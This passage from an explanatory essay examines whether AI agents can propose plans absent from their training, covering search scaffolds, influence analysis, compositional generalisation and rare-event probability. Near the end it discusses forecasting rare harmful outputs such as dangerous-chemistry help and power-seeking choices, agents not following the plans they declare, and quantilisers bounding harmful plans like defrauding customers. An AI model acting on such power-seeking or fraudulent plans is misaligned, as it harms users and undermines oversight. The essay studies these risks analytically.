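A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent samples its move. As an example of how the heads work together, suppose a tree has three branches at each junction. The penalty for used branches has a strength of 42, divided equally among the branches used so far, and the signal for the type of node has a strength of 6. These values are illustrative, but they follow the proof's construction.

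| Where the agent is | Each unused branch | Each used branch | Going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, no branch used | 2 | – | −6 |
| Junction, one used | 2 | −40 | −6 |
| Junction, two used | 2 | −19 | −6 |
| Junction, all three used | – | −12 | −6 |
| Wrong leaf | −2 | – | 6 |

In every row the right kind of move has the highest score. While a junction has an unused branch, the agent almost certainly takes one. Once it has used all three, it goes up with a probability of about 99%, even though it generally tends not to leave a junction. This is depth-first search, a standard algorithm that follows one path to its end, backs up to the last junction with an unused branch and continues from there.

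Training starts with all scores at zero, so the agent moves at random. On a tree with one junction and three leaves, a random agent finds the goal in about 28% of attempts, including about 3% of attempts in which it first reaches a wrong leaf and backs out. No rewarded attempt contains a repeated branch, and every rewarded attempt that visits a wrong leaf also contains a move back up. Reinforcement learning on the final reward alone therefore trains the agent to avoid repeating branches and to back out of wrong leaves.

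These habits don't yet work on deeper trees. When there is only one junction, the goal always lies below it, so the agent never needs to go back up from it, and its penalty for used branches can stay too weak. If the penalty were 15 instead of 42, then at a junction where all three branches had been used, each branch would score −3 and going up would score −6, so the agent would nearly always repeat a branch and fail. Yang and colleagues prove that after this stage the success rate shrinks by roughly a factor of k with each additional level.

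Training then continues on trees with two levels of junctions. The agent sometimes tries every branch at a junction that doesn't lead to the goal, and it gets a reward only if it then backs out. This strengthens the penalty until the agent backs out reliably. The proof shows that the agent then succeeds almost every time on much deeper trees, up to a maximum depth fixed in advance. In simulations with three branches per junction, agents trained on one and two levels also succeeded on trees with up to four levels.

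Yang and colleagues also consider trees in which the goal is more likely to lie behind some branches than others. If the reward shrinks with every step, the best policy is to try the most promising branches first. Their simulated agents learned to do this, so the learned distribution set the order of their search.

The proof gives a counterexample to P1, because every move this agent makes is sampled from a learned distribution, and together the moves can cover the entire tree. But the proof applies to a heavily simplified transformer in an environment that signals every dead end. A model that reasons in words usually has to judge for itself whether an idea has failed, and it may abandon a good one or persist with a bad one. The proof also doesn't establish how often large models search in their reasoning. It doesn't contradict Saparov and colleagues' result, because their transformers received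 a whole graph at once, while this agent explores a tree one node at a time.

### Scaffolds that search for the model

Tree of Thoughts, the best-known early scaffold that searches, has a model write several possible next steps in its reasoning, then explores the promising ones and backs up from the others. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) write in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* that researchers had mostly shown the benefits of such methods on rather artificial puzzles, including the Game of 24. Wang and colleagues instead studied competitive programming, where a program can test every proposed solution.

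Repeated sampling may waste effort because a model keeps returning slight variations on the same wrong idea. In one test of how much the idea matters, GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs from each sketch. Usually, nearly all the programs from a given sketch worked or nearly all failed. In another test, giving the model a correct sketch of only about ten tokens raised its success rate considerably. Finding the right idea was harder than writing the code.

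Their scaffold, PlanSearch, therefore searches over ideas. It works in these steps:

1. The model writes a few observations about the problem, typically three to six, such as "use binary search".
2. Ordinary code forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one.
3. For each combination, the model derives new observations, and the code combines those in the same way.
4. For each resulting set, the model outlines a solution. It then writes a second outline after the scaffold has told it that the first is wrong.
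5. The model turns every outline into pseudocode and then into a working program.

Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations of at most two. If each combination leads to four new observations, there are 11 × 11 = 121 sets, and two programs per set makes 242 programs. Five observations at each stage would give 512 programs. In practice, PlanSearch produced about 300 to 400 programs per problem.

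The results below are for problems published between May and September 2024, chosen so that the models could not have seen them in training. Pass@k is the percentage of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

| Model | Pass@1, ordinary sampling | Pass@200, ordinary sampling | Pass@200, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 70.3 |
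| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PlanSearch solved a share of the problems 21 percentage points higher than 200 ordinary samples did, using the same model parameters. So the ideas an agent is likely to propose depend on its scaffold as well as its model. Each idea was still a sample, but the scaffold built prompts that made different ideas likely. The phrase "a learned distribution" in P1 suggests there is only one, but a model has a different distribution for every input, and a scaffold can search over inputs.

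Someone still has to find the right program among the 200, as with any set of drafts. PlanSearch often made the first attempt worse, because spreading the attempts over more ideas leaves less probability for the most likely one. Each of its programs also takes more computation, though Wang and colleagues report that PlanSearch still performs better with the same total computation once that total is large enough.

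The last row of the table is closer to how agents work today. OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, and PlanSearch added only half a point to its pass@200. Perhaps o1-mini's own reasoning already explored most of the ideas that PlanSearch would have supplied, or the remaining problems may have been too hard for either method.

### What search adds to the proposals

Robotics experiments can cleanly separate the model's proposals from the search. In *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search*, Neary, Younis and colleagues (2025) worked with models that take a camera image and an instruction and output movements, which the robot normally carries out directly. They added a scaffold that builds a tree of possible movements, tries them in a simulator and acts once it has found a sequence that completes the task there. On simulated tasks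 such as putting a carton of juice in a basket, this raised success rates by as much as 67 percentage points.

The scaffold draws its candidates from a library Φ of several thousand short movements. If u* is the movement that the model suggests, the probability of drawing movement u is

β(u) = (1 − ε) × exp(−α·ρ(u, u*)) / Σᵥ exp(−α·ρ(v, u*)) + ε/|Φ|

Here ρ is the distance between two movements, α controls how closely the draws cluster around the model's suggestion, |Φ| is the number of movements in the library, and the sum runs over all of them. With ε at 0.1 and a library of 2,000 movements, the final term gives every movement a probability of at least 1 in 20,000 per draw. The scaffold can therefore choose a movement that works in the simulator even if the model would have been very unlikely to suggest it.

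Search promoted move 37 in the same way. But Neary and colleagues filled the library with movements sampled from a model of the same kind, so such a model had already produced even the strangest candidate. They also assumed an accurate simulator, which few agents have outside games and test environments.

Search depends heavily on good proposals. *SAGE* (Cheng, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied a planner that isn't a language model and that tests action sequences in a learned simulation of the world. On a pushing task with a goal 150 steps away, the planner succeeded 4.7% of the time when it started from random sequences, and 64.7% of the time with learned intermediate goals and learned proposals. In both cases, it started from 300 candidates and refined them over 30 rounds. When there are too many possible plans to list, a search with poor proposals may never find a good one.

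### How many plans current agents compare

PlanSearch writes hundreds of programs, far more than is practical for an everyday agent. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tests a more ordinary set-up, using three recent models with downloadable weights on household tasks in a simulator, software repairs and two sets of website tasks. In one condition, the model acts one step at a time without an explicit plan. In another, it first writes a plan, then acts step by step with the plan in its input. In search mode, it drafts several plans, the scaffold carries out each from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best outcome without knowing which attempts succeeded.

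The scaffold let the model choose how many plans to write, up to four. Over 15,598 runs in search mode, the models wrote 3.35 plans on average. The average was 3.18 on the household tasks and 3.88 on WebArena, one of the two sets of website tasks. DeepSeek-V4 wrote four plans almost every time on WebArena, so the cap probably determined how many it wrote.

Choosing one plan out of 3.35 provides less than two bits of selection, while the earlier ten-step example needed 43 bits. It can still have a large effect on success, as these percentages of completed tasks show.

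| Tasks | Model | No plan | Plan in the input | Search mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 91.8 |
| Household | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 79.6 |
| Household | Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 49.5 |
| Software | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| Software | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 29.6 |
| Software | Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 21.1 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 58.0 |
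| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 57.7 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 30.6 |

Part of the gain comes from having several attempts. To measure this, Oota and colleagues gave the agent without a plan three independent attempts and had the same judge choose among them. On the household tasks, search mode still did better by 12 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Drafting competing plans seems to produce more useful variety than starting over. On software repairs, though, all three models did better when the scaffold split the task into smaller goals and worked through them than they did in search mode.

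The study also suggests that trying plans out matters more than judging them as written. A separate model rated the written plans from 0 to 3. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4's plans scored 2.53 in search mode and 2.84 when it worked step by step and revised them along the way. But search mode completed 91% of the tasks in that comparison, while the step-by-step method completed 64%. Within each method, a plan's rating had almost no connection with whether it worked.

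By contrast, an agent that merely writes a plan often doesn't follow it. When the plan was only part of the input, agents carried out its steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs on the household tasks, the software repairs and the other set of website tasks. They did so less often when the plan was longer. These percentages are rough, since two people who checked a sample by hand agreed only 71% of the time. Still, they are a reason not to treat a list of options in an agent's reasoning as proof that the agent compared them.

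One agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the bin. It wrote two plans that differed only in whether to look for the tomato first in the fridge or on the countertop, so even a perfect method of choosing between them would have made little difference. The agent looked in the fridge, then found the tomato on the countertop, and spent the rest of the recorded run operating the microwave without reaching the bin.

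Search mode also relies on the scaffold being able to return to an earlier state before it tries the next plan. It can reset a simulated kitchen or restore a copy of some code, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. When an action can't be undone, the agent has to compare plans by predicting their effects, and the same trained model produces both the plans and the predictions.

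## What it means to recombine training patterns

A trained model writes every plan an agent compares, however many there are. According to P2, the model's distribution recombines patterns from training. A pattern could be anything from a single word to a whole plan, so P2 is testable only once it specifies which parts came from training and what kind of novelty it rules out.

### Four grades of novelty

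Suppose the online shop's totals were right a month ago and are wrong now, and an agent has to find which of the 1,000 code changes made in between caused the fault. A well-known method is to test the version halfway through the list of changes, keep the half that must contain the fault, and repeat. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so ten tests are enough. How new this plan is depends on what the training data contained.

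| Grade | What the agent does | What is absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Writes out a tutorial's description of the method word for word | Nothing |
| Filling a template | Applies the method to this shop, with its own file names and discount test | The wording |
| Composing known steps | Halves the list of changes, but tests each version by replaying last week's orders; training texts describe both steps, but never together | The combination |
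| Using a new kind of step | Proposes halving, although every training text checks changes one at a time | The component |

"Absent from training" has three senses. The wording of almost any page an agent writes is absent from training, so absence in that sense barely helps predict what the agent will propose. The absence of a component is a much stronger condition.

Wording that is missing from the training data is the easiest kind of novelty to detect. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares texts with the published training data of the OLMo models. For each word, a program finds the longest run of words just before it that also occurs in the training data, then calculates how often the word follows that run there. If "halve the list of" occurs 200 times and "suspects" follows it 4 times, "suspects" scores 0.02. Low scores indicate new wording, but that includes nonsense, so the study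 also uses people's judgements of whether an expression makes sense and seems novel.

It is harder to establish that a plan contains a component missing from the training data, because the answer depends on how finely one divides the plan. For example, a critic could say that halving a list of changes only combines familiar parts, since people look up a word in a dictionary by opening it near the middle, and a list of changes is also ordered.

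Some artificial tasks avoid this problem because their rules specify which parts can be combined. In Blocksworld, a standard planning test, the agent rearranges blocks using four operators: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Three blocks allow 18 actions, and so about 3.6 × 10¹² sequences of ten actions, though most break the rules. Any new plan must therefore be a new combination of these actions.

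Gieselmann, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-time Inference for Generative Planning Models with OCL Search*, trained small transformers on Blocksworld plans that were often longer than necessary. The best of many samples from the original model was as short as possible for 13.5% of problems. After three rounds of searching for better plans and retraining on them, their system found a shortest plan every time, using the same four operators. The original training data had included all four operators but had limited which combinations of them the model was likely to produce.

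### Arithmetic in an order the training data never contained

To test composition in a language model, researchers need to know everything in its training data. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small models from scratch on an equal mix of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and two-step problems that multiply and then add, but no problems that add and then multiply, such as "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3".

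The main model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 test problems of this missing type. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none, and a search of the web text found no copies of the test problems. Because the training data contained the steps but not in this order, the result refutes any version of P2 that allows only copying and template filling.

Lee and colleagues then tested which texts made the difference. They went back to a point in training when the model solved 17 of the 200 problems and continued from there several times, leaving out one type of arithmetic text each time. Without worked examples, which show the result of each step, the model ended up solving none. When they left out the same amount of text at random, it solved 148. Leaving out isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" reduced this to 126, while leaving out programs or verbal descriptions mattered less.

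The worked examples had the same format as the test, so without them the model may have failed partly because it had not learned how to format an answer. The model could reorder operations, but it was accurate only for numbers in the range it had trained on, so it had not learned arithmetic in general.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Nobody can retrain a large model millions of times, leaving out a different document each time. Influence analysis estimates what would happen instead. For a document x and a particular answer, the estimate is

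influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is its prediction error on the document, and f is the log-probability it gives the answer. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each parameter, and H describes the curvature of the average training error. The right-hand part of the formula estimates how extra weight on the document would change the parameters, and the left-hand part converts that into a change in the answer's log-probability. Suppose a model has one parameter, extra weight on the document would raise it by 0.02, and the log-probability rises by 5 per unit of the parameter. The influence is then 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, which makes the answer about 10% more probable.

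In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 that required simple mathematical reasoning, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They then ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on each answer.

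If a model retrieves an answer from memory, documents containing that answer should rank among the most influential. For factual questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model, each time spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one. They also searched a random part of the sample and found documents with the results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents were not among the 500 most influential.

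The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. Twenty questions asked for the slope of the line through two points. The 100 most influential documents included the formula, or a program that applies it, for 16 of these questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although their numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no such correlation for factual questions, or for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

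This is evidence against copying, but it doesn't show much composition, because a model that has read the slope formula and applies it to new numbers is filling in a template.

Computer code also had an unusually strong influence on the mathematical answers, which is consistent with a result from Lee and colleagues. They trained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same brief training in arithmetic. The model trained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. The patterns a model can recombine to solve a problem may therefore depend on texts about quite different subjects.

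The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. A more serious question is whether a high influence score identifies the right documents. Yu, Kaur and colleagues

 (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, had avoided this question by counting possible combinations, which requires no tracing of documents. Later studies have tested the scores themselves.

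Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that Ruis and colleagues did not explicitly verify that high-scoring documents had the relevant property. Sindlinger's team trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing data or changing its weight.

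Lee and colleagues found a similar limit with a related method. Over 100 training steps, the method predicted the effect of removing data well, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99, but over a full training run the correlations fell to about 0.2. Differences between types of text carried over to a second run, but rankings of individual passages did not. The finding about procedures is therefore more credible than any claim that a particular document produced an answer, because it concerns a type of document.

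### New images from old patches

Researchers can predict the recombination almost exactly for one class of image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, which it learns to do by training on real images with added noise. In theory, a network that did this perfectly would never produce anything new. Its best guess at each step would be an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to be the source of the noisy picture. As the noise decreased, one training image would get nearly all the weight.

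*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why real networks produce new images. In the networks studied, the correction to each pixel depends only on a small patch around it, and the same rule applies everywhere in the image. Each patch therefore moves towards the most similar patch in the training data, whichever image and position that patch comes from, so the finished image is a mosaic of patches from many training images.

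Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, give a formula that suits this case, because it covers data with a fixed set of possible values. Each training patch gets a weight of

exp(−β × d)

where d is the number of pixels in which it differs from the noisy patch, and β grows as the noise decreases. A noisy patch with six black pixels and three white ones differs from the black training patch in three places and from the white one in six. With β at 1, its central pixel becomes black with a probability of about 95%.

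In a finished image, every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Vertical stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, because each pixel shares its colour with six of the nine pixels in its patch, counting itself. Stripes one pixel wide don't, because only three match. The number of permitted images grows exponentially with image size, although the model was trained on only two of them.

Kamb and Ganguli compared the images that trained networks produced with those their theory predicted from the same starting noise. On four sets of small images, the theory explained about 95% of the variation in pixel values for the best-predicted network. It also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs, which can occur because distant parts of the image develop independently late in the process.

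The theory applies only partly to text. Most language models use attention, which lets each token draw on all the text before it, so they aren't restricted to small patches. When Kamb and Ganguli tested an image model with attention, their theory explained about 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for a theory in which the model reproduces whole training images. But attention seemed to turn the mosaics into more coherent objects.

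Text also has far more possible values per position than the images on which Bechara and colleagues tested their formula, whose pixels had two to eight values. With eight values, the formula's most likely value matched the network's 92% of the time for 3 × 3 patches, but only 82% for 7 × 7 patches. There are about 10⁴⁴ possible 7 × 7 patches, so most have no close match in the training data. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and may draw on thousands of earlier ones. Bechara and colleagues leave attention-based models to future work.

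*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) studies diffusion models that learn from artificial sentences. The sentences come from a layered grammar in which each symbol expands into several others by one of m rules, and those symbols expand in the same way, for L levels. If every symbol expands into two, with four rules to choose from and five levels, one starting symbol can lead to 4³¹ different sentences, or about 5 × 10¹⁸. But the number of examples a model needs to learn all the rules grows only as m^(L+1), which is 4,096 here, up to a constant factor.

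The models learned the rules for short stretches first. With too few examples, they produced sentences that were correct locally but not as a whole. Favero and colleagues found the same pattern in diffusion models trained on real text and images, where the coherent stretches grew longer with more training or data. If the models behind agents learn similarly, an undertrained one might produce a plan in which each step follows sensibly from the last but the plan as a whole doesn't reach the goal. This remains a conjecture, because the models behind agents usually generate text one token at a time, unlike diffusion models.

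### Counting combinations of skills

*Skill-Mix* makes a counting argument about composition on a much larger scale. The test gives a model a random topic and k random skills, and asks for a few sentences that use all of them. In one case, the topic was duelling and the skills were metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and an argument from what is usually true. GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast that victory was as certain as an object falling to the ground, and that only an uneven battlefield could bring defeat.

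A list of 1,000 skills contains

1000! / (5! × 995!) ≈ 8.25 × 10¹²

different sets of five. If it takes 50 tokens to illustrate one set, illustrating them all takes about 400 trillion tokens. A collection of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3.1's training data, has room for 300 billion such passages. Even if no two illustrated the same set, they would cover less than 4% of the sets. A model that can handle most sets drawn at random must therefore be producing combinations it has never seen.

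This rough version of the argument assumes that each passage illustrates only one set of skills. A passage with ten of the skills would contain 252 sets of five, so a collection of such passages could cover far more sets. The argument also holds only if the model succeeds on randomly chosen sets, because success on a few particular sets would not support it.

Yu and colleagues made a more careful calculation for GPT-4. They used a list of 101 skills and left out the 17 most common. Let p be the average share of sentences that show a given skill, q the average share on a given topic, and S the number of sentences in the training data. If skills occur independently, the expected number of sentences that combine a given topic with k given skills is

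pᵏ × q × S

The upper limits estimated from a public collection of text are 0.0144 for p, 0.0022 for q and 50 billion for S. These give about 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six, so at most 7% of the five-skill tasks and 0.1% of the six-skill tasks had a precedent in such a collection. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill tasks and 8% of the six-skill tasks. Even if it succeeded on every task with a precedent, more than a third of its five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes were new combinations.

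The assumption that skills occur independently matters most, and Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills. Some kinds of writing, such as political speeches, probably use many rhetorical skills at once. If sentences with five skills were twice as common as the formula implies, precedents could account for all of GPT-4's five-skill successes. Sentences with six skills would have to be about 80 times as common as the formula implies for precedents to account for all the six-skill successes. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the public collection is only a stand-in. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and each score is for the best of three attempts.

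The test is also limited as evidence about agents because its prompt named and defined the skills, so the model had to carry out a combination that someone else had chosen. An agent looking for the faulty change in the shop's code would have to think on its own of combining halving with replayed orders.

### Exploratory, compositional and transformative problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested whether models go beyond their training in three ways, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity. They used 40 problem generators, each built around one mathematical strategy:

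- Exploratory problems are harder versions of familiar ones. A model that has counted rectangles in an eight-sided figure must count them in a twelve-sided one.
- Compositional problems require two skills that the model has practised separately, such as finding greatest common divisors and solving polynomial equations.
- Transformative problems look familiar, but the practised method fails or becomes impractical.

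One transformative problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from a, b and c without using any letter five times. The model had learned from similar training problems to work through the cases one by one. A much quicker method is to count all 3⁵ = 243 words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which leaves 240.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 problems for each type of test. In the exploratory tests, accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

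Training improved individual skills much more than the ability to combine them. The model's accuracy rose by nearly 70 points from 13% on rotating polygons, and from 6% to 22% on matching patterns, but by only about 6 points or less on most problems that combined two skills. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomials. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a similar one reduced those gains.

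Accuracy stayed near zero on most transformative problems. It rose by 10 points on one set, but only because the old method still worked on its easier problems. On transformative problems about matrix rank, the model solved 70% before training. Training lowered that by 30 points, while raising accuracy on ordinary rank problems by 56 points.

A difference in tasks helps explain why these results seem to conflict with the perfect score of Lee and colleagues. Lee's models had to carry out two operations in sequence, while Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. Lee's models were also trained on a great deal of arithmetic, while Sun's were trained on 1,000 problems. Composition is evidently not a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

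The transformative problems don't quite test for a missing component either. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard textbook method, so Qwen had very probably seen it in pretraining. The method was missing only from the later practice problems. The model failed to switch to a method those problems didn't cover, which is different from being unable to invent one.

The scores are also old. Sun and colleagues tested four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, but only on problems of increasing difficulty, where accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The compositional and transformative scores come from 7-billion-parameter models. These scores don't establish the limits of current systems, which have since proved open mathematical conjectures.

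### Whether "recombination" excludes anything

A sceptic could reply that human inventors recombine too. A new recipe uses known ingredients, and a new proof uses known rules of inference. If everything new consists of old parts, then P2 excludes nothing and can't distinguish language models from people.

The objection holds only if a defender of P2 may choose the parts after seeing the result, rather than fixing them in advance, since any apparent novelty will then break down into familiar parts. A version of P2 that allows only copying predicts that a model will never answer a question whose answer it has not read. A version that also allows templates predicts that a model will fail at arithmetic in a new order. Both predictions are false. A version that allows new combinations predicts that a model won't use a component missing from its training, and researchers can test this by removing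 the component from training.

Sindlinger and colleagues describe two such experiments on grammar, with different outcomes. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text, and the model still learned the construction from related ones. Oba and colleagues added invented words and found that models learned the grammar of these words from direct examples but not from indirect evidence. Whether Misra and Mahowald's model recombined training patterns depends on what counts as a part. If the related constructions are the parts, the model recombined them, but if the whole construction is a single part, the model acquired one that its training lacked. The experiment shows what the model could learn without the removed phrases under either description.

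The version of P2 that allows new combinations is hard to refute for large models, because nobody has a list of the components that training supplied. It is also a weak restriction, since an agent limited to commands that programmers already use could still write a program unlike any that exists or carry out an attack that nobody has described. So any reason to expect that an agent won't propose such plans must rest on their low probability.

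## How unlikely a plan absent from training is

According to P3, plans absent from training are improbable. This is true of nearly every such plan considered individually, but it is also true of most plans that were in training, because almost any specific long plan is improbable. P3 restricts an agent only if it holds for whole classes of plans.

### One plan and a class of plans

Suppose an agent does a job in eight steps. At each step, the model gives three ordinary options a probability of 0.3 each and divides the remaining 0.1 among unusual ones. Any particular plan made of ordinary steps then has a probability of

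0.3⁸ ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 15,000. The figure is the same for a plan that every manual describes and for one that nobody has ever written down.

The 3⁸ = 6,561 plans made only of ordinary steps have a combined probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Suppose training contained 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 have a combined probability of 6.6%, and the 5,561 that training lacked have a combined probability of 36%. The other 57% of runs include at least one unusual step, since the agent has a one in ten chance of taking an unusual step each time. So this agent seldom follows a plan from its training, although each plan it might follow instead is improbable.

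A real model gives higher probability to sequences that appeared in its training data. If each familiar plan were twenty times as likely as each unfamiliar one, and their total probability stayed at 43%, the familiar plans would account for 34% and the unfamiliar ones for 9%. The agent would still produce a new combination of ordinary steps about once in eleven runs.

The total probability of a class of plans can still be small. Plans that need a component the model never learned might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ each, and a million of them would add up to only 10⁻¹⁴. P3 may therefore well be right when a component is missing from training, though it is weak when only the combination is missing.

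These probabilities also depend strongly on the prompt, so a plan that is very rare under one prompt may be fairly common under another. If something in the prompt doubled the probability of every step in one of the eight-step plans, from 0.3 to 0.6, the plan would become 256 times as likely and reach 1.7%. Over twenty steps, the same doubling would make a plan about a million times as likely.

### Rare plans over many runs

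Whether a rare plan ever appears depends on how often people run the agent. If a class of plans has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in N runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Probability per run | 1,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

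Over 100,000 runs, even the one eight-step plan from the example is nearly certain to turn up, and it appears between six and seven times on average. "Improbable" in P3 should therefore mean improbable compared with one divided by the number of runs, which is very small for a widely used agent.

The first column shows why testing may miss such a plan. A developer who runs the agent 1,000 times before release has a 94% chance of never seeing it. After 1,000 runs without an occurrence, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 0.3%, because an event with that probability would be absent from about one in twenty sets of 1,000 runs. At a probability just under 0.3%, the plan would still occur nearly 300 times in 100,000 runs.

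In their 2025 paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to get around this by estimating, for each test query, the probability that the model's answer shows a certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This is more informative than recording whether the behaviour appeared, because it distinguishes a query with a probability of one in a million from one with a probability of one in a thousand, even if neither produces the behaviour during the test. When the behaviour is a specific text, they can calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the text to appear.

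They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and plot the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score. Near the top, the points lie roughly on a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the highest scores and extend it.

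As a made-up example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and one in a million should reach about 6.5%, even though 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

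Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, both for help with dangerous chemistry and for power-seeking choices. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries, which would not hold if people deliberately looked for bad prompts. Someone also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can estimate how often an agent will propose a known kind of plan, but it can't identify kinds that nobody thought to look for.

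### What selection adds

Keeping the best of several drafts, known as best-of-n selection, also changes the probabilities. A scaffold can keep a plan of a given class only if at least one of its n independent drafts belongs to that class, so

P(the kept draft is in the class) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n × p

Sampling 200 drafts could raise the chance of choosing the eight-step plan from 1 in 15,000 to at most about 1 in 75. It reaches that maximum only if the scorer ranks the plan above all the others.

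Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the same kind of limit as a safety measure in *Quantilizers*, a paper from 2016. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution M over actions, for example one that imitates a careful person. It ranks the actions by how useful they look and keeps the top fraction q, measured by probability under M. It then draws at random from what is left, in proportion to M. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any harm c that is never negative,

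E_Q[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_M[c]

where Q is the new distribution and E is an average. Suppose one plan in a million under M would defraud the shop's customers and do 10,000 units of harm, and no other plan does any. The expected harm under M is 0.01 units per plan. If fraud scores well and q is 1%, the quantiliser chooses it once in 10,000 times, and the expected harm is 1 unit. A maximiser would choose it every time if it scored highest. Best-of-n obeys the same inequality with n in place of 1/q.

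Both results limit how much selection multiplies a risk, but the original risk may still be large. Taylor's proposal needs harmful actions to be rare in the base distribution. They may not be rare in a model's distribution, particularly after further training or when the prompt comes from an attacker.

The limits also assume that n or q accounts for all the selection. In the earlier ten-step example, revising each step raised success from 5% to 96%, a factor of 19, although the agent wrote no more text than it would have for four full drafts. PlanSearch also breaks the assumption, because its drafts come from many prompts and so from many distributions. If an agent quantilises each of ten successive decisions with q at 0.1, the limit for the whole sequence is a factor of 10¹⁰, which is too large to be useful. A developer who trains a model on its selected drafts and then selects again can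 also multiply the probability with each round.

This limit restricts what an agent can invent. If a model gives correct proofs of some theorem a total probability of 10⁻¹², keeping the best of 200 drafts almost certainly won't produce one. Whether an agent can solve such problems depends on how small these probabilities are, and Millidge's essay contains an argument that some are zero.

### The textbook from 2100

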